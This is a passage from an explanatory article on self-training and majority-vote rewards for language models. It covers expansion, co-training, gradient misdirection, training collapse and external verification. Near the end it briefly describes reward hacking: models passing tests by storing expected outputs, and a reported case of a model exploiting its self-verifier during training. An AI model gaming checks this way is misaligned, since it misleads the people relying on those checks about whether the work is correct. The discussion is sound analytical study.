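Later results are more favourable. In *Unlabeled Data*, Singh and colleagues (2008) identify large classes of problems in which adding unlabelled data significantly improves on using labelled data alone. *Unlabeled Data Does Provably Help* also argues against the view that unlabelled data only marginally reduce the amount of labelled data needed. These results are compatible with the earlier ones because they make different assumptions about the problem.

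### How neighbouring examples can correct wrong labels

Self-training tends to entrench a mistake that many similar examples share, as it did with the eleven foxes on snow. *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (2020) gives a condition, called expansion, under which self-training corrects such mistakes. Two examples are neighbours if small alterations can make them look alike. A class expands if adding the neighbours of any sufficiently small set of its examples makes that set at least c times as large, for some fixed c greater than 1. Different classes must also have few neighbours in common. Training fits the model to the pseudo-labels and penalises it for giving neighbours different labels.

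A simplified version of the argument uses 100 photographs of foxes, 60 on grass, 20 on patchy snow and 20 on deep snow. Suppose the pseudo-labels are "hare" for the 20 on deep snow and "fox" for the rest, and every group of up to 50 photographs has a neighbour outside the group. If the model must give neighbours the same label, it has to give all 100 the same label. If it used both labels, the smaller of the two labelled groups would have a neighbour in the larger one. Calling them all foxes fits the pseudo-labels best, because it contradicts only 20 of them, while calling them all hares contradicts 80. The model therefore calls them all foxes, which corrects every mistake.

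This works because the photographs of patchy snow connect the other two groups. Without them, the model could label the foxes on deep snow as hares without giving neighbouring photographs different labels, and the mistakes would remain. The wolves on snow that formed their own group in every run may be a real example of this. If the model also represents foxes and hares on deep snow similarly, the classes aren't well separated, and wrong labels can spread from one species to the other.

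The full theorem allows for imperfect consistency and a limited number of examples. According to *Self-Training* (2022), a survey, the researchers also checked the expansion assumption with a generative adversarial network, a model that produces artificial pictures. This is some evidence that expansion is realistic for pictures like those, but a user can't easily check the assumption on new data because it concerns the true classes. The survey also describes a result showing that self-training converges to the truth for simple linear classifiers after a supervised start. This requires a suitable starting point and enough unlabelled examples, so the first labels still matter.

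### Independent sources of labels

Another way to correct a model's mistakes is to train it on labels from a source that makes different mistakes. In co-training, which Blum and Mitchell introduced in 1998, two models use different parts of each example and label examples for each other. Suppose a wildlife camera records pictures and sound, and a picture model identifies foxes and hares correctly 70 percent of the time. A sound model then trains on the picture model's labels.

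The picture model's mistakes do little harm if they don't depend on the sound. Suppose it mislabels 30 percent of foxes and 30 percent of other animals. If a type of sound comes from a fox 90 percent of the time, the picture model labels 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66 percent of these recordings "fox". If the sound comes from a fox only 20 percent of the time, it labels 38 percent of them "fox". In general, "fox" is the more common label exactly when foxes are the more common source, so with enough recordings the sound model can learn the best answer for every sound. It can then provide better labels for the picture model.

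The calculation fails if the mistakes are related. Suppose the picture model labels animals on snow as hares, and snow also muffles sound. Most muffled recordings are then labeled "hare", and the sound model learns to associate muffled sounds with hares. The two models now make the same mistake and reinforce it in each other.

Many data sets don't have two separate parts, so researchers try to create different views in other ways. *CLS* (Yao, Shen and colleagues, 2022) trains two networks of the same design from different starting parameters, and each passes its confident labels to the other. The networks also exchange labels for categories a picture does not belong to, which are less likely to be wrong. Yao and colleagues limit the exchange to confident labels because exchanging everything could make the networks too similar to correct each other. But both networks learn from the same pictures,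 so they can share mistakes from the beginning.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Co-rewarding*, apply a similar idea to language models that train on majority votes. In one version, a larger model rephrases each mathematics question, and the most common answer to the original question becomes the label for the rephrased one, and vice versa. In another, the labels come from a slowly updated teacher model, like those used in test-time adaptation. A third combines the two. The table gives the percentage of problems in MATH500, a standard test, that Qwen3-8B-Base solved after training on two collections.

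| Source of labels | Trained on MATH | Trained on DAPO-14k |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 72.4 | 72.4 |
| Ordinary majority vote | 79.8 | 78.6 |
| Vote on the rephrased question | 81.2 | 78.4 |
| Slow teacher | 80.8 | 80.6 |
| Both | 81.4 | 81.6 |
| True labels | 82.6 | 86.6 |

Rephrasing the questions kept training stable on MATH, but the model still collapsed on DAPO-14k. This isn't surprising, since the same model answers both versions of each question. A new wording may change an occasional mistake, but it probably won't change one that comes from mathematics the model has learned incorrectly.

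Part of the benefit of rephrasing comes from having more questions. When Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base on both wordings, it scored 80.2 percent on MATH500 if each wording used the label from its own vote and 81.2 percent if the two wordings swapped labels, compared with 79.8 percent for training on the original questions alone. On GSM8K, a set of easier problems, most of the improvement remained without the swap. The model scored 93.5 percent without it, 93.7 percent with it, and 89.8 percent with the original questions alone.

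The slow teacher was stable on both collections. It works more by delaying the effect of the model's latest mistakes than by making independent ones. In longer runs it may therefore only postpone the failure, as it did in Sójka and colleagues' image streams.

### When wrong labels cancel out

Labels from a single model can also work if their errors don't push the parameters in a common direction. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, make this argument for majority-vote rewards. Each training step uses a batch of questions. Every question contributes a push, which is a list of small changes to the parameters, and the update is the sum of the pushes. Wilson and colleagues compare the update from majority votes with the one that true labels would give for the same solutions:

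vote update = (1 − β) × true-label update + misdirection

The number β is the shrinkage, the share of the true-label update that is missing. Misdirection is the part of the vote update at right angles to the true-label update. In an example with two parameters, suppose the true-label update is (10, 0) and the vote update is (9, 3). The shrinkage is 0.1, and the misdirection is (0, 3), or 0.3 of the length of the true-label update. If R is this last ratio, the cosine of the angle between the two updates is

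cosine = (1 − β) / √((1 − β)² + R²)

which is 0.95 here. A cosine of 1 means that two updates point the same way, 0 that they are at right angles, and −1 that they are opposite. Shrinkage alone only makes the step shorter, much like a lower learning rate. Misdirection changes what the model learns.

Misdirection can shrink in larger batches. Pushes with a common direction add up in proportion to the number of questions, B, while unrelated pushes partly cancel and their sum grows only with √B. Let ε be the share of questions on which the majority is wrong, ρ_g the average alignment between the true-label pushes of two questions, and ρ_e the same average for the errors, which measures error coherence. If a typical error is about as large as a typical true-label push, then

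R² = ε × (1 + (εB − 1) × ρ_e) / (1 + (B − 1) × ρ_g)

Suppose the majority is wrong on 30 percent of the questions and ρ_g is 0.02. The table gives R for unrelated errors and for errors as coherent as the true-label pushes.

| Questions per batch | R, unrelated errors (ρ_e = 0) | R, coherent errors (ρ_e = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 256 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| 4,096 | 0.06 | 0.30 |

As the batch grows, the unrelated errors shrink toward zero relative to the true signal, even though the votes are wrong just as often. The coherent errors never fall below 0.30 at any batch size.

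Wilson and colleagues measured the push from each solution in five Qwen and Llama models to see which case applies to majority votes. In Qwen3-4B-Base before training, the alignment between true-label pushes was 0.022 on questions with a correct majority and 0.007 on questions with a wrong one. The alignment for the errors was at most 0.0004, about the same as for a random reward.

They then compared the directions of the vote and true-label updates. Even with true labels, updates from two different halves of the questions differed somewhat in direction, with cosines between 0.37 and 0.84 depending on the model. Once corrected for this sampling noise, the cosine between vote and true-label updates was 1 within the margin of error for every model.

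These comparisons leave out questions on which all 16 solutions were right or all were wrong, because true labels then have no effect on the update. This excluded 92 of the 256 questions in one batch. Votes can still push the model on such questions, even when it found no correct answer. When Wilson and colleagues put them back, the corrected cosine was still close to 1, at 0.985, but the misdirection within that batch rose from 0.43 to 0.75 of the true-label update. Their conclusion about the average direction therefore still holds, but individual updates are noisier than they appear in the main comparison.

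### Random flips and a shared rule

The clearest test changed how errors were related while keeping their number the same. Wilson and colleagues took the true rewards for solutions by Qwen3-1.7B-Base and flipped some of them, either at random or by a length rule that marked the longest correct solutions wrong and the shortest incorrect ones right. The table gives the corrected cosine with the true-label update.

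| Share of rewards flipped | Random flips | Flips by length |
|---|---|---|
| About 10 percent | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| About 20 percent | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| About 30 percent | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Values slightly above 1 come from sampling error in the estimate. With 20 percent random flips, a correct solution gets an average reward of 0.8 and an incorrect one 0.2. The difference is 0.6 instead of 1, so the expected update is 40 percent shorter but points in the same direction. With the length rule, every wrong reward favours shorter solutions. These errors add up across questions, and at 30 percent they turn the update slightly away from the true one.

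The harm errors do depends on their coherence, their size, and how much of them lies along the true-label direction. A reward from a separately trained judge had even more coherent errors than the length rule, but its update still had a cosine of 0.98 with the true-label direction.

### Why sharpening on one question is not the whole story

The sharpening theorem of He and colleagues treats each question separately, so under it a wrong majority can only become stronger. Wilson and colleagues argue against studying questions in isolation because all questions change the same parameters. In batches of 64 or 128 questions, a question's own contribution to the update accounted for less than 1 percent of the change in the model's output on that question. In the first training batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions. They estimate that the update based on majority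 votes still made correct answers more likely on 82 percent of those questions.

They also tested the model on 134 hard problems that it hadn't trained on. The majority answer was wrong on 66 of these before training, and after 20 steps it was right on 13 of them, or about 20 percent, compared with 7 percent when drawing new samples from the same model. On the other 68 problems, the majority answer went from right to wrong only three times. This agrees with He and colleagues' own finding that training on wrongly answered problems can improve answers to others.

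Both accounts can be correct at different stages of training. Updates can point in nearly the right direction for a while but still lead to collapse if small errors accumulate. Over nine successive steps, Wilson and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.03 between the errors of different steps, compared with 0.001 for a random reward and 0.40 for the true-label updates. The errors therefore pointed slightly in the same direction and accumulated a little faster than unrelated errors would. If a model begins to answer 1 to many questions, as Shafayat and colleagues' model did, the wrong votes should become much more consistent, and a larger batch would no longer cancel them out.

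Wilson and colleagues' training runs were too short to test this. They trained only Qwen3-4B-Base, for 26 steps of 256 questions, which is less than a quarter of one pass through their data. They report that the model's outputs became much more varied after step 15 but didn't study why. Because Qwen models respond unusually well to unreliable rewards, the results may be less favourable for other model families.

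True labels worked better than votes even in these short runs. After 20 steps, training with votes had raised the accuracy of the most common of 64 answers on MATH-500 from 74.7 to 77.2 percent, while training with true labels had raised it to 84.5 percent. Doubling the batch to 512 questions didn't close the gap at step 10, so the gap probably doesn't come from misdirection within each batch.

Votes from the current model also worked better than old ones. At step 20, Wilson and colleagues replaced the current votes, which were right on 35 percent of the questions, with the original model's votes, which were right on 33 percent. The old votes delivered 63 percent of the true-label update, compared with 98 percent for the current ones. However, Shafayat and colleagues avoided collapse by keeping the original votes for the whole run. Using old votes may therefore make training more stable but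 reduce how much the model learns.

### Limiting how far the model drifts

Training on few problems is another way to prevent collapse. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with majority votes on random sets of 32 to 16,384 problems. Every run had 600 steps of 32 problems, so the model went through the smallest set 600 times and the largest about once. Training was stable with 32 or 128 problems and collapsed with 512 or more. When they repeated the runs on the smaller sets with three random seeds, training collapsed in every run with 512 problems and in none with 32.

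He et al. suggest that training on a small set of problems changes the model's behaviour only on those problems, while training on a large set changes it in general. After 600 steps, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512. This fits their explanation, but a twofold difference seems small given that one model stayed stable and the other collapsed. A simpler mechanism may also contribute. Once all the solutions to a question agree, they get the same reward and none is above average, so the question stops changing the model. With 32 problems, the votes quickly became almost unanimous, which would have ended most of the training before the model drifted far.

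Stable training can still leave the answers wrong. In a harder test, He and colleagues chose 32 problems on which the original model's most common answer was wrong and had more than 40 percent of the votes. After 100 training steps, the most common answer was still wrong on all 32, yet the model improved on two sets of competition problems. Such training would suit someone who wanted a generally better model, but not someone who wanted answers to those 32 problems, which the model still got confidently wrong.

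This matters for test-time training, in which the model trains on the questions the user wants answered. He et al. tried it on a set of 40 competition problems. Training didn't collapse, and accuracy improved on those problems and on another set. They call this a safe application, which is reasonable if "safe" means that the model doesn't collapse. But the votes can still make the model certain of a wrong answer to a particular question.

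The advice to use few problems also conflicts somewhat with that of Wilson and colleagues, who recommend fresh and varied questions and warn that errors may accumulate when a model trains repeatedly on the same ones. Varied questions make errors within a batch more likely to cancel, while a small set may limit the total change to the model. Neither paper compares the two strategies over long runs.

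When training on a large set of problems, the user can stop before accuracy falls, as He and colleagues recommend. The majority-vote reward doesn't show when to stop, so the user needs some labels. The user can test the model on a few hundred labelled questions at regular intervals and keep the version saved before accuracy fell, much as Merialdo recommended for taggers.

Labels can also keep a model from drifting during training. Arazo and colleagues included true labels in every batch, so part of the training signal stayed fixed while the model's own outputs changed. The original data that Shumailov and colleagues kept in every generation had the same effect.

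### Checking answers from outside the model

The most dependable training signal is an external check, a test of each answer whose result doesn't depend on the model. This is practical when an answer is much easier to check than to find. In the number game Countdown, a player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 3, 7, 11 and 25 and a target of 37, one solution is (11 − 7) × 3 + 25. There are 7,680 ways to write an expression with four different numbers and the four basic operations, though many of them are equivalent. Finding a solution may require trying many of these expressions, but checking one takes only three operations.

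Answers to other kinds of problems can also be easier to check than to find. A program may take hours to write, but a computer can run tests on it in seconds. Proof checkers such as Lean can verify each step of a mathematical proof that took years to find. Software can test a proposed solution to an integral by comparing numerical values at several points. He and colleagues point out that such checks stay equally reliable as the model improves, whereas a reward based on the model's confidence changes with the model.

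An external check can still miss errors, because it covers only what somebody has specified. If a program is checked only by three tests, it can pass by storing the three expected results. A proof checker can confirm a proof of the wrong theorem if someone mistranslates the problem into formal language. A model rewarded for passing such checks may learn to exploit what they miss, and its errors would then be coherent because the same trick works on many problems.

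He et al. tested a related method, self-verification, on Countdown. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on 4,000 puzzles and tested them on 1,000 others. During training, the model wrote an expression and then, given a second prompt, judged whether it was correct. This yes-or-no answer became the reward. Both models solved more puzzles after this training than after training with a confidence reward based on trajectory-level entropy.

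The paper groups self-verification with external rewards, but the model does the verifying, so the reward still depends on what the model has learned. Self-verification can work better than confidence as a reward because the model may check arithmetic accurately even when it rarely finds solutions. Suppose 20 percent of its expressions are correct and its checks are right 90 percent of the time. Out of every 100 expressions, it approves 18 correct and 8 incorrect ones, so 69 percent of the rewarded expressions are correct. If the mistaken checks are random, they only make the update smaller, as random flips do.

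Errors in the reward may not stay random. Around step 200, reward accuracy fell, which He and colleagues attribute to the model exploiting the verifier. Accuracy later recovered and stabilised above 50 percent, and the share of correct expressions kept rising. But random yes-or-no answers would also match the true rewards half the time, so accuracy above 50 percent could still include many mistakes.

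The results also depended on how well the model followed instructions. Qwen3-1.7B-Base improved with only one of the two verification prompts that He and colleagues tried. A version further trained to follow instructions improved with both, from just over 60 percent accuracy to more than 80. Countdown is a favourable test because checking an answer requires only simple arithmetic, which a calculator could do without the model. Self-verification would be more useful on tasks that no program can check, but the model's judgement is also more likely to be wrong on those tasks.
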